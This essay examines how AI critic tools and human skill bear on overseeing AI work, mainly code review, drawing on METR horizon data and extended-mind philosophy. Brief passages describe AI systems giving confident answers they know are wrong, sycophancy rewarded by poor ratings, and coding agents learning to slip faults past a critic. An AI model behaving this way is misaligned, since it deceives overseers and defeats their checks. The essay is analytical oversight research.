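# AI Tools and Human Capability in the Oversight of AI Systems

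## What an overseer does and the two ways to strengthen one

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people, called overseers, watch what an AI system produces or does, judge whether it is right, and step in when it is not. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a scan is an overseer, and so is a programmer who reads AI-written code before it reaches customers. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and AI developers depend on it when they train their models.

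What an overseer does is not fully settled. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposed a working definition after a 2025 seminar that drew on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it, so as to reduce the risk of harm. "Deliberate" excludes people who notice a problem by chance, since an overseer must be assigned the role and trained for it. Monitoring can mean reading single outputs or watching error rates over weeks. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone more senior or sending the whole system back for retraining.

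Judging comes between monitoring and intervening, and it is the hardest part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the power to act. A reviewer who spots a fault but has no authority to block the release cannot prevent the harm, and neither can one who has the authority but would not recognise the fault. The second arrangement still looks sound on an organisation chart. Overseers can also make things worse by overruling a system that was right.

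### Where overseers work

People oversee AI systems at several points. During training, they rate a model's outputs. While an agent is running, they approve or refuse particular actions, such as deleting a database. (An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps.) They also review finished work before anyone relies on it.

A wrong rating can let a bad answer through and also train a model to give more answers like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of shaping a model's behaviour, a developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives every answer a numerical score, and a wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer.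 Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that its answers score well. The truth of an answer affects this process only through the raters' choices. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will score confidence highly, and the training will produce more of it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind, names misleading information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as behaviours that unreliable ratings can reward.

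The same study measured how unreliable ratings can be. It had 475 people recruited online use ordinary web research to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Each sentence had a trusted label of accurate or inaccurate. The raters checked about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

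Jain and colleagues had about five or six ratings for each sentence, but taking the majority verdict raised accuracy only to 80.6%. If the raters had made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the same sentences fooled many raters, and these shared errors are the ones a reward model will learn. The recruiters had screened for general competence, not for skill at checking facts, so specialists might well have done better.

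### Half an hour for 27 hours of work

Checking one sentence takes a couple of minutes, but AI agents now hand over far larger pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how large with the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures difficulty in human hours, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person did.

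In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

That figure has caveats. The professionals whom METR times are as unfamiliar with each task as a new hire would be, so someone who knew the project would need fewer hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez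 Naam used internal company data to calculate horizons on real workplace tasks. At an 80% success rate, they came to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while METR's trend would have implied horizons 33 to 41 times longer. These limits don't make oversight easier, because work without an automatic check is the work that most needs a human judge, and if models fail at it more often, the judge has more failures to catch.

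Suppose an agent has finished a programming task that would take a skilled person 27 hours and is at the limit of what the agent can do. A reviewer has 30 minutes to approve or reject it. A reviewer who redid the work at a skilled person's pace would get through just under 2% of it. Reading is quicker than writing, so a reviewer who reads ten times as fast as a skilled person could do the work would cover about 19%.

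At the 50% horizon, about 50 of every 100 such pieces of work will be faulty. A reviewer who reads 19% of each piece will catch about 9 of those 50, on the generous assumptions that each faulty piece contains one fault at a random spot and that the reviewer recognises every fault in the part they read. The reviewer then approves the other 91 pieces, of which 41 are faulty. The review lowers the chance that an approved piece is faulty from 50% to 45%.

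| Reading speed, as a multiple of working speed | Share read in 30 minutes | Chance that approved work is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 9% | 48% |
| 10 | 19% | 45% |
| 20 | 37% | 39% |
| 54 | 100% | 0% |

Real reviews can be less or more effective than these assumptions imply. Some faults show only when a reader compares two distant parts of the code, and a reviewer who samples 19% at random will have read both parts only about 3% of the time. A forgotten requirement is even harder to find, because it appears nowhere in the code. But competent reviewers don't read at random. One who knows the system starts with the parts that handle money or passwords. If half of all serious faults are in the fifth of the code that such a reviewer reads, the chance that approved work is faulty falls to 33%.

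The reviewer takes everything else on trust, including the four fifths of the code they didn't read. They also trust that the agent's summary of its work is accurate and that the tests, which the same agent may have written, test the right things.

A reviewer could reasonably spend more than 30 minutes on a single piece of work. At ten times working speed, reading the whole piece would take 2 hours and 42 minutes. It is harder to spend that long on every piece when more are waiting. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, without anyone having to plan for this. With agents, that is no longer the case. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites figures from Meta showing that, over about a year, the number of significant lines in each human-submitted change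 rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same body of changes, each developer now sends roughly three times as much code to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling. The pieces themselves also keep growing. Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold rise in a year, after which half an hour of reading at ten times working speed would cover less than 2% of a piece of work at the limit.

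More review time would help only with faults that the reviewer can recognise. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat supervision as harder the further a system's abilities exceed the overseer's. They do not expect those abilities to stop at the human level. One danger they list is that a system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although the system knows they are wrong. A reviewer could read every line of such an answer without time pressure and still approve it.

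Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided, using methods such as critique by other models and debate between models. Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also mean just reviewing a large number of outputs.

### A critic or a month of training

The employer can strengthen the reviewer in two ways. One is to supply an external tool, meaning an AI system or other instrument that an overseer uses to check another AI system. The other is to build up the reviewer's internal capability, meaning the knowledge, skill and attention that an overseer has without the tool.

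Suppose a software company employs a reviewer to approve or reject code written by an AI agent, and has money for one improvement. It could buy an AI critic, a model that reads each change in full and lists possible faults. Or it could train the reviewer for a month in how the company's systems fit together and the mistakes coding agents typically make.

On a simple count, the critic may well do better than training. If it correctly flags 40 of the 50 faulty pieces in the example above, and the reviewer confirms each flag and finds nothing more, the reviewer approves 60 pieces, of which 10, or 17%, are faulty. For the trained reviewer who caught half the faults, the figure was 33%. The critic also reads everything, does not tire, and can be set up in an afternoon.

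But the 17% depends on the 40, and the reviewer cannot tell that number from the list of flags. If the company switches to a newer coding agent that makes a different sort of mistake, the critic might recognise only 10 of the 50 faulty pieces. The reviewer would see a shorter list and the code would seem to have improved, even though the share of approved work that is faulty had risen to 44%, nearly what it would be with no review. To notice, the reviewer would need some understanding of the code that did not come from the critic, which the month of training was meant to supply.

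The limited evidence from actual companies gives no reason to think that buying an AI tool is enough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may have been the most eager to adopt AI review, which would hide a real benefit. The study also found that human reviewers were shifting their attention to design and intent. This division of labour is sensible if reviewers still understand the code well enough to tell whether it carries out the design.

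*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-made changes as thoroughly as human-made ones, and 47% said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it has an interest in making review look like a crisis, though less obviously in publicising reviewers' doubts about their own understanding.

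Two reviewers might use the same critic in different ways. One opens the code behind each flag, works out why it is a fault, discards the false alarms, and occasionally finds something the critic missed. The other passes the list back to the coding agent, waits for the flags to clear, and approves. The first reviewer judges better with the tool's help, while the second only signs off on the tool's judgment. Their approval records may be nearly identical until the critic gets something wrong. The central question about AI tools in oversight is which kind of reviewer they tend to produce, and what determines this.

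## When a tool counts as part of a person's thinking

The extended mind thesis is the view that a person's thinking can take place partly in things outside the body, such as a notebook or a computer. If it is right, a code reviewer who works through an AI critic's flags might be thinking with the critic much as people think with their memories. The same might be true of a reviewer who passes the flags along without reading them, in which case the thesis would not distinguish good oversight from bad.

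Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave the thesis its best-known form in *The extended mind*. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps and can press a button to turn a shape on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds to make with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 milliseconds to imagine. Players also press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which saves them some of the imagining.

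Suppose a player has a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work is clearly part of the player's thinking. The button performs the same computation, and they see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the head. Their general rule, the parity principle, is that when something in the world does a job we would unhesitatingly call part of a cognitive process if it were done in the head, it is part of that process.

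### Otto's notebook

Beliefs are a harder case. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides what he does just as Inga's memory guides her.

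The usual response is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. Clark replies in *Memento's Revenge* that one could describe Inga the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. Otto uses his notebook with as little thought as Inga uses her memory, so the extra step explains nothing in his case either.

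This reply depends on Otto's habits. A tourist who looks into a guidebook once doesn't thereby have a standing belief about everything in it. Clark and Chalmers therefore pick out four features of Otto's case:

- **Constant use:** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it has something relevant in it.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he finds there straight away.
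- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They call past endorsement arguable, since a person might pick up a belief through subliminal perception, and Clark's later list of conditions omits it.

### The conditions applied to an AI assistant

A reviewer who runs an AI critic on every change to a company's code easily meets the condition of constant use. But Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, raises a complication that applies to everything online. Otto carries his information with him, while a phone user carries only a device for reaching it and can lose access to it when the connection drops. The entries in Otto's notebook also stay the same, whereas an AI assistant composes each answer afresh and may answer the same question differently, and its supplier can replace the underlying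 model overnight.

Easy access is the condition that AI assistants meet best. Smart complained that ordinary web pages surround the relevant fact with other material, whereas Apple's voice assistant Siri gave him Charles Darwin's date of birth as soon as he asked. Current assistants answer a far wider range of questions this directly.

Whether an assistant meets the condition of automatic endorsement depends on who is using it. Clark thought that Google on a phone would fail because people weigh up what they find there. Smart asks whether they do, which only evidence about actual users could settle. Clark allows for quick, unconscious checks like those the brain applies to its own memories, so the condition excludes only deliberate scrutiny, which is what an overseer is supposed to provide. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a language model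 in the hands of someone who uses it well "is consulted, not extended". An assistant that flags code would meet the condition for a reviewer who accepts its list unread, but not for one who opens the code behind every flag.

The condition of past endorsement is mostly not met, because the reviewer has never seen a flag before the critic produces it. It is met, for example, if the reviewer writes down the company's rules for handling passwords and stores them in the assistant. Those rules are there because the reviewer accepted them, as with Otto's address.

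By these standards, little of what an AI assistant produces is already the user's belief. But the four conditions concern beliefs, and the Tetris button doesn't store any. A programmer could slowly trace in their head every place where a program uses a password. By the parity principle, that tracing can be part of the programmer's thinking when an assistant does it, even though the assistant stores no beliefs for them. This case matters more for oversight, because reviewers want AI tools mainly for the work they do and less for what they store.

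The parity principle is also very permissive, because it doesn't require people to understand the tool's part of the work. It could hardly require this, since nobody knows how their own brain rotates an imagined shape.

### The pencil and the encyclopaedia

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that Clark confuses being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. They open with a joke in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. Similarly, a reader may need a lamp after dark, but the lamp is not part of the reader's understanding of the book. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa add that defenders of Clark's view pay too little attention to what makes a process cognitive.

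Adams and Aizawa propose that one mark of a cognitive process is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. Ink on a page means something only because people have agreed how to read it, whereas brain states, they argue, have their meaning without any such agreement. Clark replies that someone who reasons about sets by picturing overlapping circles also relies on a convention, and picturing is plainly thinking. He also quotes Adams and Aizawa's admission that it is unclear how far every state in a cognitive process needs this kind of meaning.

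That damages the proposed test, but it doesn't deal with the lamp. To exclude the lamp, Clark and Chalmers need their claim that a thing's role decides whether it counts as part of someone's thinking. Otto's notebook entry tells him where to go, as a memory would, and a lamp doesn't. Adams and Aizawa deny that a similar role is enough. They point out that human memory follows regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, and they doubt that any one science could cover both memories and notebooks. Clark answers that the brain's own mechanisms may be just as mixed, and that only research can show whether a single science is possible. This seems fair, though it makes the thesis depend on what cognitive science eventually finds.

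A language model can produce an argument while its user is absent, so it is a better candidate than a pencil for doing something cognitive, but it also looks less like part of the user and more like another person. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) suggest in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that working with generative AI is closer to thinking with another person than to using a notebook, though not the same as either. The early examples in this literature were mostly about memory, where a good tool stays fixed and passive, whereas generative AI produces new proposals.

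Another objection is that if a notebook can be part of a mind, it is unclear where the mind ends. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat. Clark agrees that he wouldn't know everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* just because he had bought it and kept it in his garage, and the conditions on Otto's notebook are meant to exclude such cases.

Networks make bloat harder to avoid. If Otto's notes are on a server on the other side of the planet, the server seems to become part of his mind. Smart observes that requiring a tool to be in direct contact with its user's body would rule out almost any extension through the Internet. He also doubts that distance matters in itself. In a thought experiment adapted from Daniel Dennett, he imagines someone whose hippocampus, a part of the brain, is in a jar on another continent and exchanges signals with the rest of the brain over a network.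 If the person behaves as before, it is hard to say why the hippocampus should no longer count as part of their mind.

The conditions therefore have to limit what counts as part of a person's thinking. When an AI assistant is always available, whether it counts depends mainly on whether the person automatically endorses what it produces. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail their test for anyone who was not "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". That description now fits many office workers. Requiring automatic endorsement also has an odd consequence: if two people use the same assistant, the one who accepts its output less critically counts as having the larger mind.

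### Degrees of integration

Later defenders of the thesis rely less on parity. People mostly pick up tools to do what their brains do badly, so a search for tools that resemble the brain will miss the most useful ones. Heersmink's *Mind and Artifact* takes up an alternative that the philosopher John Sutton calls the complementarity principle, which holds that the inner and outer parts of a thinking system can have different properties and do different jobs, provided they work together. An AI critic fits this principle better than parity, because it is useful to a reviewer for reading 20,000 lines without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people.

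Heersmink also abandons the search for a sharp line and instead describes dimensions along which a person and a tool can be more or less integrated. None of these is a necessary condition. He applies them to a tourist's map and to Otto's notebook, and the last column of the table below applies the main ones to a code critic that a reviewer uses every day.

| Dimension | Map on a city trip | Otto's notebook | AI code critic |
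|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable access | High | High | High while the service is running |
| Durability of the relationship | A few days | Years | Until the company changes models |
| Trust | High | Automatic | Depends on the reviewer |
| Ease of use | Grows with practice | Very high | High |
| Ease of interpretation | Grows with practice | Very high | High for the flag, often lower for the reason behind it |
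| Fit to the individual | None | Very close | Some, if it has the team's rules |
| Who does the processing | The person | The person | Mostly the critic |
| Change in the person | Slight | His habits form around it | Depends on how the reviewer uses it |

Heersmink separately considers which way information flows. It can flow one way, from a road sign to a driver, or both ways, as when Otto writes an entry in his notebook and later reads it. In the closest kind of integration, each step depends on the one before, as when an author drafts an outline, sees a gap, fills it and then changes the outline. Information flows one way when a reviewer only reads the critic's list. The integration is closest when the reviewer asks why the critic flagged a line, checks the answer against another file and then asks a better question.

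On this measure the more careful reviewer is more integrated, which is a better result than automatic endorsement gave. But trust also counts towards integration, whether or not the tool deserves it, so the careless reviewer's higher score on trust offsets their lower score on the flow of information.

Ease of use can also mislead. A carpenter stops noticing a familiar hammer because it moves as the hand directs. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo discuss a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements during the game. The player may feel the same flow as the carpenter, although the racket controls some of the movements. A review tool that sorts changed files by importance could be just as easy to use. The reviewer would read from the top and might never notice that the tool's ranking had determined what they looked at.

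### The abacus and satellite navigation

In an essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, classifies tools by what happens to people when the tool goes away. Expert abacus users can put the abacus aside and calculate on one they picture. Krakauer calls such tools complementary. He calls calculators and satellite navigation competitive, because they improve people's performance only while people have them. Afterwards, he writes, "we are no better than when we started". The terminology is unfortunate, because satellite navigation is complementary in Sutton's sense of the word.

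The philosopher John Danaher examines this contrast in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He suspects that tools lie along a spectrum, and notes that Krakauer's favoured examples are all like training wheels, which a rider uses for a while and then discards. Danaher thinks much better with a pen and notepad than without them. He hasn't outgrown them and doesn't expect to, but they don't do his thinking for him. A tool can therefore fail Krakauer's test without being bad for its user.

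Danaher also considers a broader objection, that new tools change which mental tasks people need to perform. Someone with a to-do list has to write, keep and check it instead of remembering what to do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Edwin Hutchins similarly holds that a shopping list brings different skills to the task without changing memory itself. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will make people forgetful, but hardly anyone now wishes that writing had never caught on. Danaher accepts the point but gives it little weight, because one good outcome doesn't guarantee another, and if AI becomes better than people at every mental task, they may have no other task to move on to.

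The example of writing is less reassuring for overseers than for most people. A driver who can't find the way without satellite navigation loses little as long as it works, but an overseer's job includes the cases where the tool fails. When the critic misses a fault, the reviewer has to find it without help. Unaided accuracy, meaning how often an overseer is right without the tool, therefore matters even in a company that never intends to switch the tool off. But it only roughly predicts how the overseer will do when the tool is wrong, because even a capable reviewer may not look for faults if the critic reports none.

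Krakauer's essay offers examples but no measurements, and it classifies objects when it might be better to classify how people use them. Heersmink says that a visitor who navigates a city with a map will eventually know the streets well enough to do without it. A driver who uses satellite navigation might also learn the streets by studying the suggested route before setting off.

### AI extenders

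Hernández-Orallo and Vold's 2019 paper *AI Extenders* makes the removal test part of the definition of an extended mind. It defines a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and improves their cognition, and whose removal takes away all of that improvement or more. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 of 50 faults alone and 40 with an AI critic, and after a year the company withdraws the critic. If the reviewer finds 20 again, the critic was an extender. If they now find 12, they have lost more than the critic gave them, which the paper calls atrophy. If they find 35, they have learned most of what the critic could do, which the paper would describe as internalisation.

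Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish both extension and internalisation from externalisation, in which a person hands over a task and takes back the result. Their example is translation. Someone who feeds a whole novel into a translation program has externalised the job. If they study the output and pick up elegant turns of phrase, they have internalised some of the program's skill. If they work through the text with the program, leaving it the easy sentences, translating the hard ones themselves and correcting whatever makes no sense, the program extends them. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect extension to work much better than either the person or the program alone, provided the person knows a little of both languages. They argue for this but don't test it. The condition matters because someone who didn't know the languages couldn't tell which sentences made no sense.

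The two code reviewers differ in the same way. The reviewer who looks at the code behind each flag is using the critic to extend their own judgement, while the one who waits for the flags to clear has outsourced that judgement to the critic.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold also explain that an AI extender is riskier than a notebook because it can model its user and adapt to them, filling in for their weaknesses as it finds them. They warn that the extender may take over faster than the user gains from it, until the user loses control. They want people to be able to remove an extender without being disabled. This is compatible with their definition, since a person can lose everything the tool added and still be as capable as they were before.

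In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is basic to human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about both the threats and the promises of AI. If he is right, it is natural for an overseer to rely on an AI tool. But some AI tools may still differ from the tools people have absorbed before. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article on AI in education, accepts the comparison with calculators and search engines when people delegate looking things up or following a procedure to AI, but finds it misleading when they delegate drawing many considerations together into a conclusion. An overseer's verdict on a piece of work is usually this kind of conclusion.

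### What the thesis settles for oversight

If Clark and Chalmers are right, an overseer's judgement is not flawed merely because part of it took place in a machine. On their view, testing an overseer without tools is not necessarily the best measure of what the overseer can do, just as testing Otto without his notebook is not necessarily the best measure of what he can do. An employer can reasonably ask how well the reviewer and the AI critic do together.

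Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go much further in *Position*, arguing that developers should treat AI as part of the human self, and that safety has to come from designing person and machine together, not from constraining the machine from outside. They acknowledge that careless delegation could erode people's skills and make them too ready to accept what a machine suggests. But oversight needs someone who can disagree with the system they are judging. If the critic and the coding agent run on the same model, a reviewer who makes the critic part of their own thinking also takes on any blind spots it shares with the agent.

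The thesis can't be used to judge whether a particular extended mind is a good one. Clark and Chalmers give the clearest example. Twin Otto is exactly like Otto, except that some time ago he wrote down the museum's address as 51st Street. His notebook meets every condition as fully as Otto's. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks there. A reviewer who came to rely on a faulty critic as Twin Otto relies on his notebook would sincerely believe that bad code was sound, and would approve it.

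## When an assisted overseer understands what is being approved

Twin Otto goes to the wrong street because he would never think to question his notebook. A code reviewer who trusted an AI critic that completely would have stopped overseeing. A reviewer who examines every verdict, however, treats the critic as an outside tool rather than as part of their own thinking.

In *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, Clark (2015) calls the general problem the extended knowledge dilemma. The more carefully Otto checks whether his notebook is accurate, the less it works like memory. If he never checks, some philosophers would deny that the notebook gives him knowledge, even when the address is right.

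An employer need not care whether a critic counts as part of a reviewer's mind, since that doesn't make the company's code any safer. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, also deny that a tool must fade from its user's attention to count as part of the user's mind, which would ease the conflict in theory. In practice the conflict remains because reviewers have limited time, and a critic saves them work only to the extent that they don't redo what it did. Overseers therefore need a way to rely on a tool without examining it at every step, while still catching it when it goes wrong.

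### Keeping the tool noticeable

Philosophers call a tool transparent when a skilled user stops noticing it. A blind person used to a cane, for example, feels the kerb rather than the cane. *Varieties of transparency* points out that this means seeing through a device, whereas people who call for transparency in AI usually want to see into the system.

Many designers aim for tools that nobody notices. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, thinks this is dangerous with AI, because AI systems can classify things in ways that people wouldn't. He cites an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on a neural network trained to recognize pictures of cars. They altered some car pictures so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and the network then classified them as not being cars. Someone who relied on such a network without noticing it would adopt its odd classifications, and might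 find out too late to do anything about them.

In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler wants AI tools to stay noticeable without getting in the way, like a road sign, which a driver can read without stopping and can still disbelieve. His example is a device that clips onto a supermarket trolley. Its lights show how far a product has travelled, and a small face shows how the shopper's choices compare with other people's. Shoppers said it didn't disturb them, though it slowed them down, and they compared more products when the face was neutral or unhappy. Wheeler takes this as a sign that they could assess the device critically, which seems a stretch. They thought harder about their groceries, but nothing he reports shows that they would have questioned the distance if it had been wrong.

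His proposal leaves out that a driver can doubt a sign to Edinburgh Castle only if she has some idea where the castle is. The critic is already as noticeable as a road sign, because the reviewer who waits for its flags to clear sees every one. But that reviewer has no independent understanding of the code to check the flags against. Noticing the flags also doesn't help when the critic misses a fault, because it raises no flag.

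### Fluent reliance that can break off

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, argue that people can use an AI tool without noticing it and still be responsible about what they believe. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of its wearer. Saira, who is blind, has worn one for a year and no longer notices the voice. When it names a door, she is aware of a door ahead. One day EarSpeak fails to name the table in her kitchen. Saira knows the table is there, so she notices the omission and begins to suspect the device.

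Amna buys an early version of EarSpeak that doesn't report closed doors. She has to think about every silence, finds this exhausting, and returns the device. Naeem and Hauser expect people to give up many unreliable tools because they can't relax while using them. In another version of the story, Amna can't return the device. She learns to trust it when it speaks and to conclude nothing when it is silent, until this takes no effort. Her way of using the device is then reliable even though the device still isn't.

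Amna's rule is less useful in code review. A reviewer can believe a critic's flags and conclude nothing from their absence, but approving a change mostly means relying on that absence. If a lack of flags proves nothing, the reviewer still has to read the code, much as other early users of EarSpeak kept using their canes.

The theory behind these cases is virtue reliabilism. According to plain reliabilism, people know something if it is true and they came to believe it through a process that usually produces true beliefs. Clark retells a counterexample from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A man named Temp reads the temperature off a broken thermometer, while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading. Temp is always right, but he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because his success doesn't come from any skill of his.

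Virtue reliabilists such as Pritchard and John Greco therefore add that the success must come from the person's own cognitive ability. Pritchard requires only that the person deserve a significant share of the credit. A traveller can learn the way to her destination by asking a stranger, provided she wouldn't ask an obvious tourist or believe an obviously false answer.

A process becomes one of a person's abilities through epistemic integration, which means relying on it in a way that lets them notice when it stops being reliable. In Orestis Palermos's undemanding version, the person doesn't need to be able to explain why the process works. Their ways of forming beliefs only have to be connected closely enough that a failure in one would show up as a conflict with the others.

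Naeem and Hauser describe two routes to this. A user can study the tool, as Saira might if she were a computer engineer who followed reports of EarSpeak's faults, or work with it for a long time alongside other sources of information, until its mistakes start to feel wrong. The second route is slower, and users have little protection until they complete it. It may be slower still with AI critics, because a reviewer's feel for one model may not apply to its replacement.

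Clark asks for even less than Palermos. He imagines that Temp's helper takes Wednesdays off, and that Temp's brain learns to discount the thermometer on Wednesdays without Temp being aware of it. Clark counts this as a real, if unconscious, form of care about the truth. Naeem (2020), in *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?*, objects that people take responsibility for a source only if they can become aware that it is failing. Oversight requires this awareness, whoever is right about knowledge. A reviewer who unconsciously discounts a failing critic may make better decisions, but can't report the failure or ask the company to withdraw the critic.

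### Rare, subtle and seemingly random faults

Whether users notice a failure depends largely on what they already know. Naeem and Hauser imagine a cardiologist whose surgical AI tells her to cut an important vein. She was trained to protect that vein, so she suspects the AI. Philosophers call her prior belief a rebutting defeater, which is evidence against the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the source is unreliable, such as a calculator's flickering display.

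Non-experts have fewer defeaters. Faiza, another of their characters, asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. She knows the deep sea is dark, so she would reject the answer that they get it directly from the sun, but she would have no reason to reject the answer that they eat certain rocks.

Naeem and Hauser admit that some faults are hard to notice. EarSpeak might miss one table in a hundred, call tables "desks", or fail for reasons too complicated for Saira to see any pattern.

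A calculation with invented numbers shows how slowly a reviewer might discover a rare fault. Suppose a critic gives the wrong verdict on 1% of code changes, and a reviewer independently checks one change in ten and always recognises a wrong verdict. The reviewer will see a wrong verdict about once in 1,000 changes, or once in 100 working days at ten changes a day. If an update then triples the critic's error rate, the reviewer will wait about 33 working days on average to see the next wrong verdict. By then the critic will have made about ten mistakes, nine of them on changes the reviewer didn't check, and the reviewer won't be able to tell from the one they saw that the error rate has tripled.

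More checking would help with rare faults but not with subtle ones, because the reviewer would look at the faulty code and see nothing wrong. If faults seem random, the reviewer can't learn a rule like Amna's.

Naeem and Hauser reply that designers should make tools fail conspicuously, so an EarSpeak that shuts down at the first sign of trouble may be better than one that keeps guessing. This only works for failures the device can detect. They also recommend that tools prone to many subtle errors stay noticeable in use, and so concede much of Wheeler's point. Finally, they argue that a process with rare errors can still be reliable, so its user isn't irresponsible for occasionally believing something false. Drivers trust road signs in the same way, and the law helps them by forbidding tampering with the signs.

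This is a plausible account of responsible belief, but it is less useful to overseers, because faulty code does the same damage whether the reviewer approved it responsibly or carelessly. Overseers may also face a more adversarial environment than drivers do. If a developer trains a coding agent to satisfy a particular critic, the agent may learn to make exactly the mistakes that the critic overlooks.

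### Knowing that it is wrong and understanding why

Suppose the critic flags a line of code that writes a customer's password to a log. A reviewer may know the line is a fault only because the critic is usually right. A reviewer who understands the fault also sees that it matters because support staff can read the log. They could say that the line would be harmless if it recorded only the login time, and they would object to an error message elsewhere that displayed the password.

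In *Where is the understanding?*, Toon explains this difference through two people watching a plane take off. Tom may know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of air to its pressure, without seeing how it relates to the wing. Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, sees how the facts depend on one another and can say what would happen if the wings were flat. Toon draws on the philosopher Stephen Grimm, who holds that people who grasp a principle can apply it to the world and anticipate how changing one variable would change the others.

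Toon thinks understanding of this kind is often partly outside the head. His example is Dutch roll, in which a plane in turbulence rolls while swinging from side to side. Barbara remembers the relevant principles, but to connect them she has to write down equations, sketch the plane and draw arrows around the wings. Toon argues that she clearly understands Dutch roll, and that her understanding is partly on the paper. If Tom asks about swept-back wings, she can work that out on paper too, so she isn't just following a recipe.

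Others hold that the person has to do the understanding. According to the philosopher Robert Rupert, thinking depends heavily on outside props but happens inside the head. Toon doesn't claim to refute this, and notes that on either view a researcher studying Barbara's understanding would have to let her keep her pencil. Pritchard, in *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, accepts that knowledge can extend into tools but argues for limits on what can be extended. Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension*, says that people understand an idea by connecting it to their background knowledge, which lets them use it flexibly in new contexts.

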